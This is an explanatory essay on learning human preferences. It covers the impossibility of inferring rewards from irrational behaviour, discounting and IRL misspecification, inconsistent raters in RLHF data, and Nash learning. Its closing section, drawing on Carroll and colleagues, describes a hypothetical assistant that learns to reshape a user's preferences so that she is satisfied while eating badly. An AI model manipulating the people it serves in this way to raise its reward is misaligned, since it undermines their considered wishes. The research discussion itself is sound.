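Consider a man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says every evening that he wants to stop. His behaviour is consistent with wanting to stop and finding it hard, which is what most people would conclude, but also with wanting to smoke twice as much. This is because, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the man's actual behaviour. What he says in the evening doesn't rule out any reward function, because speaking is one of his actions and therefore part of his policy.

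Three pairs of this kind are especially easy to construct:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | He wants nothing at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants to smoke and to say that he wants to stop |
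| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He always does the thing he least wants to do |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Each predicts every cigarette and every complaint. If the learner followed the man on holiday or into hospital, all three pairs would also fit the new behaviour it saw there. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell had recognised in people who act optimally, which a learner can reduce by watching them in many different environments.

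The possible cost is large. A machine's regret is the difference between the score it could have achieved for the person and the score it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about regret that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. To see why, compare any reward function R with its exact opposite, −R:

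regret under R + regret under −R = best possible score under R − worst possible score under R

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half the gap or more. Suppose a machine can either buy the man's cigarettes or hide them, and the right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. If it always buys them, its regret is 2 if he wants them hidden. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whatever he wants, and no policy can guarantee less.

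This is a limit on what a machine can guarantee, and most machines would do better in practice. Nobody seriously believes that the smoker always does what he least wants, but the learner needs a reason to rule this out, and the smoker's behaviour does not provide one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

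### Preferring simple explanations

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest.

If a planner-reward pair fits the smoker, running the planner on the reward function produces his whole policy. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. The shortest program for a degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

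A pair that people would find reasonable probably needs a much longer program. To describe someone affected by anchoring, for example, the planner must specify how much an irrelevant number changes the price she offers for chocolate and, separately, for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details require information beyond the policy, since people from different cultures can explain the same behaviour differently. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

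Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot reliably distinguish a reasonable pair of planner and reward function from a pair in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of its reward. Reversing both takes very little code and leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, a man who wants to stop smoking and pursues this goal badly behaves exactly like a man who wants to keep smoking but is built to pursue, just as badly, the opposite of what he wants.

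The argument depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign have short programs, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also count two pairs as similarly simple if the lengths of their programs differ by less than some constant. But under a standard simplicity rule, which halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of code, a ten-bit difference makes the pair with the shorter program about a thousand times more likely.

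A defender of simplicity could use this gap, but would have to justify choosing the language that gives the answer they want. A language with very short programs for "temptation" and "regret" would favour the ordinary explanation of the smoker. But anyone who chose it for that reason would be using it to hide an assumption about which human actions are mistakes.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still combine those pairs, using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

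### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that what someone says he wants when he is calm and has nothing to gain by lying counts for more than what he does during a craving. This assumption is close to Watson's account of valuing, and it would settle the smoker's case.

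It would not settle every case, since in a calm moment Huckleberry Finn might condemn the sympathy that stopped him from turning in Jim. People also disagree about which choices are rational, as Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 when they asked people about Allais's gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner that adopted a person's opinion of her mistakes might therefore get a different answer depending on whom she had last spoken to.

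A language model might be a convenient source of these assumptions. People have written extensively about temptation, regret and self-deception, and a model trained on their writing can probably predict how most readers would judge the smoker. The proof still applies, because writing about mistakes is human behaviour too, and the designer must decide whose judgements to trust and how far.

Another possibility is to look inside the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, and both fit her choice.

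If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if a variable called "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. A brain scan would raise the same difficulty, because a scientist would first have to decide which activity represents a goal and which a belief.

### Why discounting leads to broken plans

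Some departures from ideal rationality are regular enough to express as a formula. For example, the hyperbolic discounting behind Cheever's broken plans multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), where k determines how steeply the value falls. Exponential discounting instead multiplies it by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives an example with money. If k is 1 and a woman measures delay in days, she chooses $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but if both payments are thirty days further away, she plans to wait for the $110.

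In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals, if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is. The choice between two dates depends on the ratio of their weights. To guarantee that a person won't change her mind as both dates approach, the ratio between one day's weight and the next must always be the same, which is true only of exponential discounting. The ratio changes for the woman choosing between payments, because tomorrow has half the weight of today, while day 31 has 31/32 the weight of day 30.

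*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, applies this to a gym. A woman can buy a membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. She discounts by 1/(1 + t), and going home is worth 0:

| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits | Total |
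|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −16 | 30 | |
| Value before she joins | −1 | −16/2 = −8 | 30/3 = 10 | 1 |
| Value once she has joined | already paid | −16 | 30/2 = 15 | −1 |

Before she joins, joining and exercising is worth 1, which is better than going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −1, and going home is better. This could not happen to an exponential discounter. Before joining, an exponential discounter values the whole plan at −1 plus γ times the value of exercising once she has joined, so the plan can be worthwhile only if exercising will be too.

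What the woman does depends on how she deals with her own inconsistency. If she is naive, she assumes she will keep to her plan, so she buys the membership and then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would not exercise, so she never joins. If she is resolute, she joins and exercises because that was the best plan at the start. An exponential discounter behaves the same way in all three cases, but a hyperbolic discounter with one fixed reward function may behave differently in each.

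A learner that sees the sophisticated woman walk past the gym could easily infer that she does not care about the benefits. Even a learner given her reward function and the way she discounts cannot identify a single best policy, because her preferences before she joins favour exercising and her preferences afterwards favour going home. Most designers would probably side with her earlier plan, but they would then be deciding which of her conflicting preferences should take priority.

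### What a correct model still leaves open

Skalse and Abate's main result concerns a designer who wants to use a person's reward function without reproducing her impatience. The designer tries to work out what she should do under another discounting rule, one that gives the next step a different weight relative to the present. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner has the right behavioural model and unlimited data. The person may be naive, sophisticated or resolute, and she chooses with Boltzmann noise. In almost any environment that eventually ends and where choices affect what happens next, for every reward function she might have, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under the new rule.

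The gym can illustrate this. Suppose two naive women discount by 1/(1 + t) but have different reward functions:

| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The second woman likes having a membership card, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from it. Before joining, both women value joining at 1, the first because she expects to exercise and the second because she likes the card and plans never to go. After joining, both value exercising at −1. If β is 1, each woman joins 73 per cent of the time and, once she has joined, exercises 27 per cent of the time.

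A machine that counted later rewards in full should encourage the first woman to exercise, which would give her a total of 13. The second woman does best by buying the card and going home. The machine could not work out which woman it was helping from any number of visits to this gym.

This result is less sweeping than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because different observations can sometimes narrow the possibilities. If the two women moved to a gym where the benefits took one step longer to arrive, exercising would be worth −6 to the first woman but still −1 to the second, and the first would almost stop going. A designer could also assume that few people enjoy membership cards for their own sake, which is another normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

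### Learning from people who give in

Evans and colleagues showed how a learner can infer what people want if it has a good list of the ways people go wrong. Their program considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future and how randomly they choose. Some do not discount at all, and the others are either naive or sophisticated. The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate how well each possible person explains a series of actions.

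In one example, a woman sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. The program infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. A sophisticated woman with similar tastes takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop.

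In another example, someone chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, whereas a model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. They take this as support for their model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided.

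The judges also relied on context to explain the same route. A group of 120 people who had already seen the woman go to the café on two earlier trips gave the highest ratings to the explanation that she had been tempted. People who hadn't seen those trips more often explained her trip to the doughnut shop by saying that she preferred that branch or didn't know the nearer one was open.

This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the list of possible people excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners from the start. The program also defines the woman's preferences as what she would want without discounting, which in Ainslie's terms is her long-range interest rather than her short-range one. This definition seems right for the café but may be wrong for Ainslie's miser.

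The program also assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that other attempts to learn how people fall short of their goals make the same assumption, and studies how to infer a reward function from someone who is still learning. This approach would suit Plott's account, on which people discover their preferences through practice. An AI system that treated someone's first clumsy attempts as settled behaviour would infer the wrong preferences.

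### When irrational people are easier to read

A person who makes mistakes can sometimes reveal more about what she wants than one who makes none. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases and measured how well a learner could infer their reward functions. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their chances of success, and others weighed losses more heavily than gains. The study used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the learner's inferences could not be checked against it.

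The first experiment used 20 small artificial environments and 64 possible reward functions. When the learner knew which bias a person had and how strong it was, every type of bias except loss aversion could make her desires easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational person. The learner benefited most when it could observe her for longer.

For example, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not she likes to go fast, because merging is the best move either way. A short-sighted driver who loves speed leaves the road to overtake, whereas one who cares less about speed merges. After watching the far-sighted driver in the simulation, the learner still gave each of the four possible reward functions a probability of about a quarter. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it typically gave the true reward function a probability of about a half.

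Random errors can also help a learner infer desires. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, the learner can infer only that she prefers tea. If she sometimes chooses coffee, a learner that knows how noisy her choices are can also infer how strongly she prefers tea, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Chan and colleagues give an extreme case in which a learner can infer the reward function completely from noisy choices but can infer nothing about it from perfectly rational ones.

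The learner gets all these benefits only if it has a correct model of the bias. When it wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For instance, someone who can see only a few steps ahead may take a small reward nearby because she has not noticed a larger one further away. A learner that models her as having seen both will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

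This result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that Boltzmann noise approximates many biases well. That finding depended on estimating β from behaviour, whereas Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which assumes that people make few random errors. They also found that a learner that knew the type of bias often did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. But real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has identified, so even knowing the types may be difficult.

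### How small errors become large ones

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that standard methods cannot guarantee that a slightly wrong behavioural model will lead to only a slightly wrong reward function. Designers who gradually improve their models therefore cannot count on better results each time. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite.

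If a learner is even slightly wrong about a person's discount rate or about what her actions lead to, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is already a very large error. This holds for both optimal and Boltzmann-rational people in almost every environment.

The cause is an ambiguity that is harmless when the model is right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited data from an expert leaves part of the reward function undetermined. Suppose a woman's discount factor γ is 0.9, and her reward function gives her 9 for entering a café and takes away 10 when she leaves one step later. After discounting, the loss is worth −9 when she enters, so the two rewards cancel out and don't affect what she does. Nobody could tell from her behaviour whether her reward function contains them, or a pair a million times larger.

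Now suppose the learner assumes γ is 0.9 but it is actually 0.91. The gain and loss no longer cancel, and entering the café gives her a net loss of 0.1. With the pair that is a million times larger, the net loss is 100,000, which would outweigh almost anything else she wants. Under the learner's model, both reward functions fit her behaviour equally well, so the learner can't use the data to choose between them.

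Small errors in recording behaviour can be even worse. Someone who chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time prefers tea, and someone who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time prefers coffee. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their reward functions rank the two drinks in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of behavioural models, no level of accuracy in recording behaviour guarantees any distance below 1. However, their scale ignores how strong preferences are, so mistaking which drink someone slightly prefers would count as a complete reversal, even if being served the wrong one would hardly bother her.

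An error about β is harmless if the person is Boltzmann-rational and the rest of the model is correct, because it only multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Setting β too high does harm when people also have systematic biases, because the learner then mistakes those biases for deliberate choices.

These are worst-case results that allow every possible reward function. Chan and colleagues' learner could tolerate errors about the strength of a bias partly because it considered only 64 reward functions, none of which contained enormous gains and losses that cancelled out. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true one. They do not claim that inverse reinforcement learning is useless for imitating an expert.

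Researchers can keep improving their models of human error, but they are unlikely to remove every mistake from them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. A machine could also try to learn the behavioural model from data, but the first attempt ran into serious practical difficulties.

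### Testing for a bias

An observer may be able to find out more about a person by influencing what happens to her than by only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from the results and gradually comes to favour the option that seems best. The observer sees her choices but not their results.

Suppose a woman chooses between two restaurants. The first serves a good meal 80 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent of the time, but she notices only half of the good meals and remembers the other half as bad. She behaves exactly like an unbiased woman whose restaurants serve good meals 40 and 25 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if an observer sees only her choices, no method of deciding which woman it is watching is reliably better than tossing a coin, however long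 it watches.

Confirmation bias works differently, because it depends on what the person already believes. In the model, the surer the woman is that a restaurant is good, the more likely she is to remember a bad meal there as a good one. She may then go to the worse restaurant forever, increasingly certain that it is excellent. A learner that took her choices at face value would also become more certain of its mistake as it gathered more data.

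The observer could test for this bias by arranging a series of bad meals at her favourite restaurant and seeing where she goes next. An unbiased woman would go elsewhere, but one with a strong enough confirmation bias would return. If she was confident enough at the start, the observer can make the chance of misjudging her as small as desired with a finite number of bad meals. Biechy and colleagues also describe a gentler version of the test that never overrides her choice of restaurant.

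The test assumes that the observer controls the outcomes and only needs to decide between two known types of person. It also requires somebody to disappoint the person being tested on purpose, perhaps many times. We don't yet know whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening. The test also couldn't distinguish the woman who notices only half of her good meals from an unbiased person, because she remembers bad meals correctly and would react to a series of them in the same way.

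## Inconsistent answers in the feedback that trains AI

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is given a full description of what a person would do in every possible situation. A company training a language model has much less, typically a few ratings from each of many people. It rarely asks anyone to judge the same answer twice, so its data usually cannot show whether a rater would say the same thing tomorrow. Researchers have begun to check this by giving people the same moral choice several times and by searching existing datasets for repeats.

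### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight characteristics of each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes, and drinking before the illness. Each session contained 60 choices, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions.

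Response stability is the share of times that a person gave her more frequent answer to a repeated case. If she saw a case ten times and chose the same patient eight times, her stability was 0.8. On average, people departed from their more frequent answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from it about 34 to 38 per cent of the time, rather than 50, because one side usually comes up more often than the other in six to ten tosses.

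People changed their answers more often in difficult cases and when they took more characteristics into account. Those who thought for longer gave slightly less stable answers, so haste does not explain the pattern. A Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores would predict some of this pattern, since a choice between two patients with nearly equal scores is close to a coin toss. Changed answers therefore do not show that anyone's priorities changed.

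To look for changes in priorities, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for agreement that would occur by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, the stability is 0.6. Models fitted to 60 noisy answers would differ somewhat even if the person's priorities stayed the same. That error should not depend on the time between sessions, but agreement fell as the gap grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, which suggests that priorities drifted slightly over a week or so.

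Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few characteristics and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more characteristics, then narrowed them down too |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many characteristics in much the same way |
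| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most characteristics and changed how much weight they gave them |

The researchers also trained a neural network for each person on 80 per cent of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The networks made 16 more errors per hundred predictions for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because no model can perfectly predict a person who answers identical questions differently. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also became more common as time passed after the training session. A language model trained on many people's answers together had a smaller gap between the two groups, of 5 errors per hundred predictions, but it made more errors than the personal models in all four groups.

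### Reflection or fatigue

Suppose a woman begins by weighing years of life against dependent children, but by the fourth session considers only years of life. She may have worked out what matters most to her, or she may be tired of comparing long lists and have found a shortcut. An AI learning her preferences should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but her choices could be exactly the same in both.

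The people who kept using many characteristics are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a settled view yet, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and waiting. Or they may believe that such a serious decision deserves full consideration every time. In that case, the learner could work with their current preferences and point out where they contradicted themselves.

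Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner needs people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked participants who completed all five sessions how much each characteristic had influenced their choices. The answers matched the choices least among people with stable responses, who tended to name more characteristics than they seemed to have used. This difference between groups was only borderline significant and disappeared when people ranked the characteristics instead of scoring them. The finding is still a reason for caution about self-reports, as are the choice-blindness experiments, in which people gave reasons for choices they had not made.

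The study has other limits. The participants were not doctors, no real patient depended on their answers, and changes over several years might look different. About two thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three valid sessions, and the people who did may have been unusually conscientious.

### Three scores for one greeting

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistencies in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, including the non-attitudes that Converse found among voters and the constructed preferences that Slovic described.

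In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They assigned each case to one of the four types:

| Type | Example | One person's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no view | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
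| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the task or the reply | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

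These cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for disagreement. The researchers also sorted the cases into types partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes. None of the four cases about ethics or politics did, so they give little support to the worry that raters have no real views on the questions that matter most for alignment.

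A broader count in PRISM is also hard to interpret. Of 683 pairs of ratings that one person gave on nearly identical prompts, 136 differed by at least 15 points. But the reply was the same in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so in many of the others the rater may have preferred one reply to the other. A robustness check that uses the same similarity threshold gives very different totals, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain the difference.

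PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar requests. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning, yet 16.7 per cent of people's ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points between the two requests. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a similar request in different words at 0. In each of the other four pairs, one request should have seemed more harmful than the other, but 7.9 per cent of ratings went clearly in the wrong direction, such as a score of 100 for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 for a more graphic version.

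Because there were only seven pairs, the results depend heavily on whether the wordings were equivalent, and a single researcher decided that. The two reactor requests received average scores of about 80 and 65. Many raters may have thought a request to maximise power output sounded more like engineering than sabotage. Two harmless questions about the education of bank executives received the same average score.

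Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the verdicts that a company would use in training. They divided the variance of each person's scores on a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of a random selection of all that person's scores. People with a ratio below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. When the researchers removed the more inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their simulation, which drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts flipped with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones. The researchers do not explain how these counts produce the percentage.

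This ratio measures how widely a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether she would score the same prompt the same way twice. A woman might think it harmless to ask how a school records grades but harmful to ask for its pupils' personal details. Her privacy scores would vary widely because of this sensible distinction, while someone who gave every privacy question a 90 would look consistent. Removing raters with high ratios may therefore favor strict raters as well as reliable ones. A company also couldn't easily identify people with high ratios in advance, since age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio.

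Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering raters in this way improves a trained model.

### Whether a better model of noise would be enough

A defender of current methods could reply that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable raters. A designer can estimate a separate β for each person, or a separate noise level for each question. If scores for greetings are nearly random, such a model will give them almost no weight, which is roughly what Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for non-attitudes. They accept that these tools exist and that someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But they object that a rating from someone with no view needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and a single noise scale doesn't distinguish the two.

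The defender's reply works well for greetings but less well for the reactor requests. If one wording raises most people's scores, collecting more ratings of that wording will not remove the effect. A model could account for the wording, but someone would first have to decide that this difference in wording should not matter, which is another of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

Without repeated questions, a model also has to estimate the noise in a person's ratings from how far they differ from its predictions. It may then mistake unusual tastes for carelessness. Even repeated questions would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater could repeat their own scores every time, and the model would still average two different qualities.

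### Cycles that no rater has

Perfectly consistent raters can also produce data that no set of scores fits. The odds of choosing A over B are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. The Bradley-Terry model implies that:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If people choose A over B twice as often as B over A, and B over C twice as often as C over B, the model must predict that they choose A over C four times as often as C over A. It cannot represent a cycle in which most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

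Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the problem with a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three raters have the following rankings of three answers, and never change them:

| Rater | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Maria | A, B, C |
| Tom | B, C, A |
| Priya | C, A, B |

Maria and Priya prefer A to B, Maria and Tom prefer B to C, and Tom and Priya prefer C to A. Each answer beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. If the raters compare all three pairs equally often, the three answers get equal fitted scores. If the dataset leaves out one pair, the top score goes to A when the missing pair is A and C, to B when it is A and B, and to C when it is B and C.

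The pooled percentages would be the same if all the answers came from the adviser who ranked three meeting places differently on different days, or from one person who had a real cycle of preferences and followed each preference two thirds of the time. A cycle in pooled data therefore does not show that any individual is incoherent.

Pooling can also hide differences between populations, because different populations can produce identical pooled comparisons (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*). For example, if half of the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, the vote on every pair is tied. It is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But the raters' favourites are A and C in the first population and B and C in the second. Researchers can check whether individuals are coherent only if the dataset records who made each judgement and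 includes the same person's comparisons of all three pairs.

### Replacing the score with a game

In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which does not give each answer a score. It uses a model that looks at two answers together and predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. It then treats training as a game between two players, who each propose an answer and try to have people prefer theirs. A player's strategy, π, gives a probability to each possible answer. Apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, the aim is to find the π that does best against its toughest opponent, π′:

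maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(answer from π preferred to answer from π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If one answer beats every other by a majority, both players always choose it. In the example with Maria, Tom and Priya, a player who always chose A would lose two thirds of the time to one who always chose C. The equilibrium is to choose each answer a third of the time. If the opponent chooses A, this strategy wins half the time:

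(1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 1/2

The terms are for answering A, B and C, in that order, and the total is the same if the opponent chooses B or C. As long as the model predicts all three pairs correctly, the solution does not depend on which pairs the raters compared.

The equilibrium treats the three raters equally but gives each of them their favourite answer only a third of the time. If Maria could reject an answer and ask again, she would have a 56 per cent chance of seeing her favourite within two attempts and 70 per cent within three. Pásztor and colleagues propose training a second player that sees the first answer and tries to beat it. In this example, the second player would reply to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A, which would raise Maria's chances to 67 per cent within two attempts and 100 per cent within three. Her preference would still become clear only when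 she stopped asking.

Nash learning does not represent people in proportion to their numbers, either. Kim and colleagues note that if 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time, and that ordinary RLHF does the same if it has no penalty for changing the original model. Nash learning mixes answers when no single answer beats all the others, so disagreement among raters is not enough to produce a mix.

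Another option is to keep the scores and add a term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, represent each answer by a score r and a set of coordinates. In the simplest version, the coordinates place the answer on a circle, and the model becomes:

log odds(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + c × sin(angle from A to B)

If the three answers have equal scores and are evenly spaced around the circle, setting c to 0.8 reproduces the two-to-one votes. Huang and colleagues report that their full model improved accuracy on a benchmark by 1.23 per cent when built on a small language model. This gain does not show how common cycles are, or whether they come from individuals or from pooling.

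### Giving recent ratings more weight

Nash learning is designed for preferences that form cycles, but it does not allow for preferences that change. A learner can allow for change by giving old choices less weight, using the factor w from the discussion of Parfit. One simple rule is:

w = γ^(number of sessions ago), where γ is between 0 and 1

Suppose a woman chose one kidney patient in her first three sessions and the other in her last two. If every session counts equally, 60 per cent of the evidence favours the patient she chose first. If γ is ½, so that each session counts half as much as the one after it, 77 per cent favours the patient she chose later.

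In 2024, Seongho Son and colleagues developed a method that gives more weight to recent choices in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. This weighting assumes that a later answer is better evidence of what the person wants now. That is true if the woman changed her mind after reflection. If she was tired in the last two sessions, the rule gives more weight to the answers she gave while tired. If she was guessing throughout, it makes the estimate less reliable, because with γ at ½ her five sessions provide only as much information as about three equally weighted ones.

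The rule also needs a rate for discounting old answers, and the right rate differs between questions. Heavy discounting would suit the questions on gay rights, where Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change, but not most of the others they examined. In a pooled dataset, the ratings may have changed because the company hired different raters. A rule that favours recent ratings would then favour the new raters' preferences, even if nobody had changed their mind.

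Keswani and colleagues suggest matching the method to the cause of the inconsistency. Giving recent answers more weight suits people who have revised their views for good reasons, while training methods that tolerate random errors suit people whose answers fluctuate. For people who are still discovering what they want, the learner could model that process and aim at the preferences they will eventually reach. It is unclear from the kidney study which method to use for its least stable group. Predictions about this group got worse over time, which seems to favour giving recent answers more weight. But people in this group also decided faster than those in the other group with unstable answers, which may indicate noise.

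A designer could let a rater rest and then ask her again. If she went back to her earlier answer, fatigue would be the more likely explanation for the change. If she kept the new one, she might have thought it through or got used to the shortcut.

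## AI systems that change the preferences they learn from

When a rater gives a new answer, the system she is rating may have changed her mind. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food.

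Like the young Russian's wife, who had to decide which of her husband's instructions to follow, the assistant has to decide which of Alice's to follow. But it can also influence what the later Alice wants. If its training rewards her satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She then eats badly without guilt and is sincerely content, although the Alice who gave the first instruction would have been horrified.

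### Rewards that depend on the person's state

Researchers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. In their dynamic-reward version, the system's action can change θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function:

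reward = R_θ(state, action, next state)

Each of these functions can score any action, including one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. The health-conscious Alice can therefore give a low score to the fast food a later Alice will order.

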